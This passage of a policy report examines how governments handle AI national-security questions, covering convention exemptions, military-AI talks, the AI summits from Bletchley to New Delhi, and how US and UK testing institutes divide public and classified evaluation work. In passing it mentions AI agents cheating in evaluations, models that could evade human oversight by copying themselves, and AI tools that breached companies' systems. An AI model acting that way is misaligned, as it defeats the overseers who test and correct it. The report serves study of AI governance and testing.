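Critics object that governments have exempted some of the uses that could do the most harm, such as mass surveillance and selecting military targets. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". It also argues that the convention's unclear scope makes the law less predictable, especially since private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

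European governments reply that they never gave the EU power over national security, and that other law already covers the excluded activities. The European Commission (2025) also stresses that security activities outside the convention must still respect human rights and democratic processes. The United States extends the argument about authority to civilian AI. A US representative quoted by the Inquirer explained American objections to the UN's Scientific Panel by saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

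People in Europe can challenge an intelligence agency's surveillance under human rights law, so "unregulated" is too strong a word for it. But this law does not fully replace rules about AI. A court can decide whether a surveillance programme was necessary without learning how often the model wrongly flagged innocent people as spies. The AI Act also does not require member states to have good oversight before they benefit from the exclusion, so the strength of the reply about existing oversight depends on how good that oversight is in each country.

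Companies can impose some limits through their contracts, such as forbidding customers to use a model for certain kinds of surveillance. This protection has weakened in the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The memorandum lists accountability among its four aims, but it leaves the government to supervise itself.

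The limited output of other forums weakens the argument that military AI belongs in them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes a growing number of discussions in 2025, including the UN secretary-general's first report on military AI. That December, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on military AI, according to the United Nations. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one, as did Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The talks, held over three days in June 2026, were the first of their kind at the UN, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

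Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text and left open whether any future rules would be binding. No EU country voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained. European governments can therefore say they want military AI handled elsewhere more credibly than the United States and Russia, which have resisted rules in the forums to which the subject was sent.

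## How have AI summits combined public and closed sessions?

The host of each AI summit sets the programme and the guest list, and so decides which security subjects come up and who discusses them. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Britain ran a smaller meeting alongside a broad one. The leaders of the smaller group signed further texts at Seoul in 2024. France then turned the summits towards investment and innovation.

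### The broad first day at Bletchley

The UK government held eight roundtables on 1 November 2023, which it had announced two weeks earlier in its programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable advances in model capabilities, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. At the other four, participants discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Biosecurity and cybersecurity came under misuse, so Britain did not reserve these topics for its allies.

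The UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023) includes 27 foreign governments, more than 40 academic and civil society organisations, about 40 companies and industry groups, and seven multilateral organisations. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are on it. An Irish minister later told parliament about joining two roundtables, on AI's integration into society and on international collaboration, and about a separate meeting with an Indian minister (Dáil Éireann, 2023).

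The roundtables were broad, but they were not public. A week after the summit, MPs asked Matt Clifford, one of two representatives Sunak had appointed to prepare it, where agreement had been hardest. He named some themes but declined to go into "individual contributions in closed sessions" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The UK government published the main points of each roundtable after discussing them with that session's chair. Bletchley therefore had closed sessions on both days, and the first day differed mainly in having more participants.

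The public result of that day was the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government, New Zealand was on the list of confirmed attendees but joined the declaration only in October 2024. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations. He also said the drafters had to keep it relatively high-level because of the well-known differences between China and Western governments.

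### Two meetings on the second day

The October programme already included two parallel meetings on 2 November. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, would meet her foreign counterparts to agree next steps. The table combines the programme with Clifford's evidence.

| Meeting | Chair | Countries | Main result |
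|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtables, 1 November | One for each roundtable | 28 and the EU, including China | Bletchley Declaration |
| Small group, 2 November | Sunak | Ten and the EU, without China | Safety-testing statement |
| Ministers, 2 November | Donelan | All 28 invited, and China took part | Agreement to produce a scientific report |

Sunak planned two sessions for the small group, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the first, governments and international bodies, including the UN, would discuss priorities for the next five years. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were due to join online. Company leaders, academics and civil society would attend the second session, on testing.

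In *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government also published notes on three other roundtables held that day. Donelan, Dowden and James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired them. Participants discussed skills, disinformation in elections, public services and development. The notes do not mention national security or cover Sunak's sessions. The public learned what his group agreed, but much less about how its members reached agreement.

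### The safety-testing statement

In the statement, the UK government lists ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also took part. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies, presumably because he treated Google and its subsidiary DeepMind as one. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Britain added the French company Mistral because it releases its models openly, and also invited Elon Musk's xAI.

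Participants agreed that models should be tested both before and after release. They listed national security as one of several "critical domains" for testing, alongside the safety of the population and serious harm to society, but did not specify which tests each domain requires. Clifford told MPs that the security testers wanted to know, for example, whether someone could use a model to carry out a large-scale cyberattack, and whether it could help plan a biological attack from start to finish.

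Each government accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test the frontier models developed in its own country. It would work with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate". A partner needs both compatible aims and technical skill, and the government in charge can still decide that cooperation is not appropriate. The participants set no procedure for applying.

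Governments used a different criterion for sharing results. They planned to share evaluation outcomes with other countries where companies would deploy the model, provided they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". This could cover Brazil or Kenya, neither of which was in Sunak's group. If British testers found that a new model could help someone break into hospital networks, and the developer was about to release it in Kenya, Britain could tell the Kenyan government that hospitals needed better defences but withhold the prompts that had worked. Britain could also decide that even a warning was too sensitive, and Kenya would have no grounds for complaint under the statement.

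The agreement is also voluntary. Clifford acknowledged that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he thought they had entered it in good faith. The parties' enthusiasm varied from the start. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, promised in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that the American and British testing institutes would work "in lockstep". Singapore had agreed to build evaluation tools with Britain. The German government wrote that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute and looked forward to exploring cooperation.

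Clifford gave MPs two reasons for leaving China out of the testing talks. The first was jurisdiction, as he said that Chinese AI companies served only customers in China and Western ones served only customers elsewhere. The second was that the participants had "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation" and were discussing intrusive tests. The first reason explains China's absence, but not why Britain didn't invite India and Brazil to Sunak's meeting, since American AI companies had customers in both countries. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, also pointed out that the commercial separation from China might not last. Values and existing security ties explain the membership better.

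Britain set up both a forum that included China and a G7-like forum at the same summit. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, praised Britain for inviting China "rather than replicating a G7-like forum" (University of Oxford, 2023). This fairly describes the first day and Donelan's meeting, but Sunak's group consisted of the G7 members, the EU and three others, and Clifford called it the "G7-plus-plus track".

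### Was China there on the second day?

Journalists initially reported that China had missed the second day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues wrote for Reuters on 2 November that Britain had not included Chinese representatives in the talks, and Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* also reported that China was absent. China was not on the British list of "like-minded" participants, and its delegate was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph.

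On 3 November, China's science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, the Japan Times reported. When reporters asked why Wu had not appeared in public, the ministry referred them to the British government. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries' participation, according to a Reuters report in Kontan.

On the first day, Dowden said that some sessions for like-minded countries might not be appropriate for China. That explains why Britain excluded China from a meeting, but not why it stayed silent about the one Wu attended. Reuters mentioned other possible reasons: Britain may have wanted to present a united front, China had not backed the testing agreement, and Wu was junior to the other participants, so protocol may have kept him out of the photograph.

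When asked at his press conference why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing, Sunak did not clearly explain why. He replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, and that Britain wanted to engage with China while protecting itself against risks. He had spoken more broadly in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he said a serious strategy "has to begin with engaging all the world's leading AI powers".

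Clifford gave the clearest account on 8 November, when he told MPs that China had taken part fully in the ministers' meeting under Donelan and had supported the scientific report. He said Britain had always intended Sunak's parallel meeting for like-minded countries only. He denied that China had objected to the testing plan. The organisers had decided early on that it would never be appropriate "to have that conversation with China", so they did not put the plan to China.

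Other accounts put Wu in a more senior meeting. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) refers to his presence at the "closed-door government leaders' meetings", and Kontan's headline has China at a "leaders' AI meeting". Clifford is more likely to be right, because he helped organise the summit, the programme had set out both meetings in October, and the Chinese ministry described Wu's meeting as ministerial. China was therefore present on the second day, but almost certainly not at the meeting where governments and companies discussed testing. Britain could have prevented most of the confusion by publishing a list of participants for each meeting.

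### Seoul, 2024

At the second summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. The UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes the leaders' session as having "a limited number of participants", who would report on how they were fulfilling their commitments from Bletchley.

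The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration represented the same ten countries, plus the EU, as Sunak's group at Bletchley. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they acknowledged the earlier testing statement and announced their ambition to create "an international network among key partners". Britain had originally chosen the group for one afternoon, and it became the basis for longer cooperation.

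The annex mainly covers scientific work, such as comparing test methods and monitoring safety incidents. The leaders wanted this cooperation to rest on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". They mentioned good research security practices but not national security, and they would share information about models "as appropriate", which allows them to withhold it.

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, made safety commitments at the Seoul summit, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*. They promised to publish how they would measure their models' risks, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not reduce extreme risks. No Chinese company had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. A voluntary promise about a company's own conduct was easier to extend to Chinese companies because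 it did not require them to give foreign security testers access.

The hosts intended the ministers' session for 30 countries, the EU and the UN, all of which were contributing to the *International AI Safety Report*. Using contribution to the report as a criterion for invitations brought in China, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) lists among the participating governments. The number who came is less certain, but The Asia Business Daily reported 21 delegations and 22 senior figures from companies.

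Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Compared with the Bletchley signatories, the list in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland. Attending a broad session did not guarantee that a country would support the result. MLex (2024) confirmed that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements.

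Ministers also discussed dangerous capabilities in more detail than the leaders did in their annex. They agreed that severe risks could arise if a model gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself. They linked the weapons risk to the treaties banning such weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. States can evidently name these dangers in a large group, even if they would not compare detailed test results there.

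The published programme has no separate session on national security. Officials may have discussed the subject privately, since delegations at summits routinely hold bilateral meetings, but the programme would not show this.

### Paris, 2025

France renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit and emphasised innovation and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, criticises the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British security think tank. President Macron announced €109 billion in private investment, and the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion fund.

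According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers relegated discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* to a back room. Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on emerging security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. These side events could inform the officials who attended, but the organisations that ran them could not make agreements for governments.

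Ó hÉigeartaigh credits France, like Britain before it, with bringing rivals the United States and China to the discussions, and reports that Chinese experts called for cooperation on reducing AI risks. At the summit, South Korea's science minister raised AI's growing power consumption in a session on competitiveness and sustainability, and met separately with American, EU and Singaporean officials to discuss technological cooperation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*.

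The final statement became the subject of a public dispute after a draft leaked on the first morning. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign, and observers speculated that the language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. JD Vance, the US vice president, told delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

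Britain also refused. Its spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and dealt too little with hard questions of national security. It is unclear from this remark which questions Britain meant, so it is hard to know what wording would have satisfied it. As host at Bletchley, Britain had been able to give security its own meeting and text, but in Paris it could only accept or reject the French organisers' draft.

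Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that safety and security needed their own channels. He expected that trying to combine them with economic growth and social issues at the next summit would produce weaker results on all of them.

### New Delhi, 2026

India's summit in February 2026 produced the most widely endorsed declaration of the series. Discussions of safety continued alongside the main events. For example, AI Safety Connect, a group that brings together policymakers, companies and researchers, held a session on 20 February. The speakers included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, the head of the OECD and a vice president of the World Bank, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

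Nicolas Miailhe, who founded AI Safety Connect, said at this session that his organisation had also held a closed-door workshop that week on "some specific nuts to crack". It had also run private scientific dialogues with senior industry figures and planned to publish the findings. People can speak more frankly at such events than in a plenary. A private organiser can bring in participants from countries whose governments distrust each other, but it cannot give them access to state secrets or commit any government to act.

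The open part of the session covered subjects that may eventually need confidential channels. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, supported common reporting of AI incidents, which could develop into an international response centre. Such a centre would probably receive reports of cyberattacks, whose details governments might be unwilling to share with all its members. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that small states cannot set the rules for AI systems made elsewhere, but can test how well their own policies work and cooperate on standards. Singapore belongs to the small testing group as well as the broad forums. Malaysia, whose minister described a new South-East Asian network on AI safety, was not in the Bletchley group.

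Neither the RUSI commentary on Paris nor Digital Watch's report on the Delhi session describes a closed meeting of governments about national security. Such meetings may still have taken place, since neither source is a full record of its summit and governments do not always announce them, as Wu's unacknowledged attendance at Bletchley shows.

### How a summit is prepared

Bletchley is the best-documented example of how a host combines public and closed sessions. Donelan opened formal talks in early September 2023, two months before the summit. Clifford and Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative, then began discussions with countries and AI companies, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Diplomats call such representatives sherpas because they do much of the work before the leaders arrive. Clifford told MPs that he had been in contact with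 the White House and the US Commerce Department, weekly at first and then daily. He had also worked with the Chinese government. Britain published the declaration on the first day of the summit, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand.

The host also controls the invitations. Donelan invited the Irish minister, for example, and Clifford said the second day had "a separate invite list". Hall and Ray criticise the process as opaque. Participants from outside government received their invitations a month or less before the summit, while British visas took three weeks on average. Hall and Ray argue that this contributed to a list dominated by European and American research institutions. Late invitations can therefore make a meeting less inclusive than the host intends.

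Separate texts allow governments to join only the parts they support. China could endorse the Bletchley Declaration and the scientific report without taking a position on Western testing, and the small group could agree on tests without negotiating the wording with China. The Seoul leaders likewise kept their annex separate from the ministers' statement. The drawback is that outsiders have to compare several lists of signatories to find out who agreed to what.

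The host writes the chair's summary and nobody else signs it, so it can include ideas on which participants did not agree. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that developers might have to prove some models safe before deploying them, and that governments should begin testing while a company is still training a model. Participants also debated whether openly released models were too risky or useful for transparency and innovation. The summary uses phrases such as "multiple participants suggested" and attributes none of these proposals to a country or company.

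Summarising a closed session without attributing views encourages candour, since a government can suggest an idea without having to defend it publicly. It also gives the host considerable power over the record, because a reader cannot tell whether two delegations or twenty supported a proposal, or whether the host left out an objection.

### Announced summits to 2028

Geneva is due to host the next summit in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after it, in 2028. The Swiss government's priorities do not name national security, but they would not prevent Switzerland from adding a closed session on it. AI Safety Connect intends to hold events in Switzerland and, between summits, at the UN General Assembly.

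Earlier plans for the series changed a good deal. In November 2023, Britain expected South Korea to help host a small virtual summit within six months and France to hold a full one after a year. Clifford said both hosts had accepted the idea of an AI safety summit but would decide its focus themselves. The Seoul summit gained an in-person day for ministers, and the French summit took place three months later than planned, with a new name and different priorities. Governments that want to discuss security with chosen partners don't have to rely on the Swiss or Emirati hosts. They can use other meetings, as G7 leaders did over lunch at Évian in June 2026.

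## How do government testing institutes divide open work from security work?

Testing institutes work year-round and do not need a summit host to set their agenda. The British and American institutes publish their general methods and some of their results, but keep dangerous details and much of what they learn from unreleased models inside government. In June 2026 President Trump created a second division by putting security agencies in charge of classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

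### From safety to security

Britain set up the first publicly funded AI safety institute in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, after Sunak had promised to share its work with the world. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces the US AI Safety Institute to an executive order President Biden issued the same year. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Both institutes relied on companies to give them access voluntarily. The American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

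On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute (AISI). He also gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

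In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that the AI Security Institute would take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He also wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them, which kept loss of control within the institute's remit. In March 2025 the institute published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control.

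The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Even so, national security is prominent in CAISI's remit, which includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten it, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick did not mention loss of control. He also told CAISI to compare American AI with adversaries' systems, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The last task could complicate joint work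 with foreign institutes, whose governments may want to base regulation on test results.

CAISI stayed within NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements, although Axios had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI development. Its priorities did change. In a presentation, NIST (2026) put AI adoption in the American economy first among CAISI's five focus areas, which also included tracking competition with China.

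By late October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The remit on NIST's page for the centre is almost word for word the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the change appears to be mostly in name.

### Open work in the International Network

The institutes do much of their open work together in the International Network. Its members publish their shared methods, but only ten belong: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Unlike Sunak's group at Bletchley, the Network includes Kenya and represents Germany and Italy only through the EU.

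In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third, larger exercise on AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from every member except the United States. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and were less interested in how particular models performed.

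Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants tested two models in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Mandarin, and gave them about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools. Two other models judged whether the tested models had behaved safely, and people then reviewed those judgements.

In English, the agents passed about 40% of the tests. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the testers treated the gap only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe. They gave firmer advice about the AI judges, which disagreed with people in 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient than people in most languages. A government that relied on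 such judges alone would probably overestimate how safe an agent is.

Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two openly available models on two public sets of hacking exercises and varied settings such as the number of attempts and the randomness of the answers. More randomness made one model less accurate and had little effect on the other. Doubling the text an agent could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no additional successes. The models also ran into software bugs on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their abilities.

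Cybersecurity is one of the most sensitive subjects in frontier AI, but the participants could publish this work because they used public exercises and models anyone could download, withheld the models' names, and asked questions about method.

### What should evaluators publish?

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Under the agreement, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report how uncertain the results are, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings understandable to policymakers. They should also describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.

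The last point is hard to apply to security testing, because outsiders cannot repeat a test whose questions are secret. The members acknowledged that openness about methods might help someone reproduce a harmful capability, but they did not settle what evaluators should share.

Canada's institute later proposed an answer called "selective disclosure", which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Evaluators would be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, along with techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. This would prevent misuse and keep the questions out of new models' training data, where they would make the test unreliable. The proposal is one member's view, not a rule of the Network.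 At the same meeting in Seoul, the members completed their first joint guidance, which is for independent evaluators and covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

The Network's technical work also serves political aims for at least one member. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members, such as Kenya or Singapore, can agree with CAISI on how to report uncertainty without sharing that aim.

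### Closed work within the US government

In November 2024, shortly before the United States hosted the Network's first meeting, the US institute announced a separate domestic group for security testing, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The institute chaired the group, and its first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the group had participants from more than ten agencies.

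The members develop tests together, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The arrangement adds the other agencies' specialist knowledge to the institute's contacts with AI companies. A nuclear laboratory, for example, can judge better than a standards agency whether a model's answer about weapons is correct, but may not be able to explain its judgement publicly.

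CAISI gets the models it tests through agreements with developers. When it announced new agreements in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A normal version might refuse to help with a weapon, which would tell testers about its safeguards but not how much relevant knowledge the model contains. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could obtain by getting past them.

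Evaluators from across government may take part in these tests, and they give feedback through TRAINS. Lutnick had asked CAISI in 2025 to lead unclassified evaluations, but within a year its agreements with companies also allowed testing in classified settings.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order that demoted NIST to a consultative role. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

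1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' cyber capabilities, and determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
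4. The government and the developer select these partners together, so that they can use the model early to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for AI models. It also limits the classified benchmark to cyber capabilities, so the benchmark does not cover biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

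The agencies had until 1 August to finish, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had settled the details of the tests. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) notes that the official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

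The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it could publish more about the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests adding government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the security agencies would still make the final decisions. An extra assessor would take time, which matters if the government has only 30 days.

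Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the secrecy undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. The secrecy also means that if the NSA decides a model falls below the threshold, foreign governments can't tell whether the model is fairly harmless or the test was poor.

### How CAISI does both kinds of work

The examples below show that CAISI and its successor do both open work and security work, and that work on a security subject need not be secret.

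| Work | Main partners | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on evaluation | International Network | The agreed practices |
| Assessments of Chinese models | Sometimes the UK institute | Published findings |
| Chemistry benchmark | Scale AI, a US company | Overall results, but not the test data |
| Tests of unreleased models | Developers and TRAINS agencies | Few details |
| Classified cyber benchmark | NSA, Treasury and CISA, with NIST consulted | The executive order, but not the threshold |

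The chemistry benchmark, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI had experts write 600 questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models typically answered half of them correctly, and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as possibly dangerous. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said the benchmark's developers held back the data so that models could not have seen the questions before. Keeping the questions secret makes the test more accurate as well as safer, and the published results still show the public that current safeguards have a weakness.

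The division was disputed for much of 2026. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. These officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to continue testing and share its findings within government.

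Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI work with the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He accepted that some results would stay secret. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

Some publication continued. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that it may resist attempts to hijack it or bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can bypass the safeguards anyway. The United States gives up little by publishing a report like this, because the model belongs to a competitor and anyone can examine it. The report does not show whether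 officials had lifted the pause for unreleased American models, which involve companies' confidential information and possible advantages for US intelligence agencies.

### What bilateral agreements add

Two institutes can cooperate on work that would be difficult to arrange among ten. The United Kingdom and the United States agreed in April 2024 to collaborate on research and carry out at least one joint safety test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. That December, their institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how both institutes have also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities in the companies' systems. A company is probably more willing to reveal such weaknesses to two governments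 than to the whole Network.

The partnership also produces public work. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A quick assessment is useful here because a developer cannot recall published weights.

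Britain has made similar arrangements with other countries. Under a May 2026 agreement, the British and Australian institutes track how people could use frontier AI in cyberattacks and how it could strengthen defences, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June. Germany has no seat of its own in the Network, so the bilateral tie gives it a more direct link to the British institute.

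Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it evaluated Claude Mythos, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) describes this as an attempt to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. Britain also depends on American cooperation, since most of the companies whose models it most needs to test are American. Executive Order 14409 allows US agencies to share their classified assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention foreign testing institutes, so any British access to those assessments would need some other basis.

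### Did broader safety lose ground?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that removing bias from AISI's remit could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The department's other work on bias partly addresses this concern. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, one of the programmes Kyle named, supports ways of reducing discrimination, which is a different task from checking frontier models for it.

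Britain's AISI still does some work on ordinary users that has little to do with national security. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which measures in five languages whether AI systems reveal what they are when people ask. The institute also still studies loss of control.

The criticism is stronger in the American case. Carvao (2025) saw the creation of CAISI as a shift from reducing long-term risks and ensuring public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. CAISI's remit supports this reading, although the centre has done some work on wider problems. For instance, its researchers have written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Such cheating makes it harder to know what a model can do and whether people can trust it.

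Defenders of the institutes point out that they survived. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission would continue under a new name, and that this reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. Later events partly support this view. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the agreements of May 2026, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in law. A focus on security plausibly helped CAISI keep its political support and its access to models, but nobody can know whether an institute with the old name would have lost its funding.

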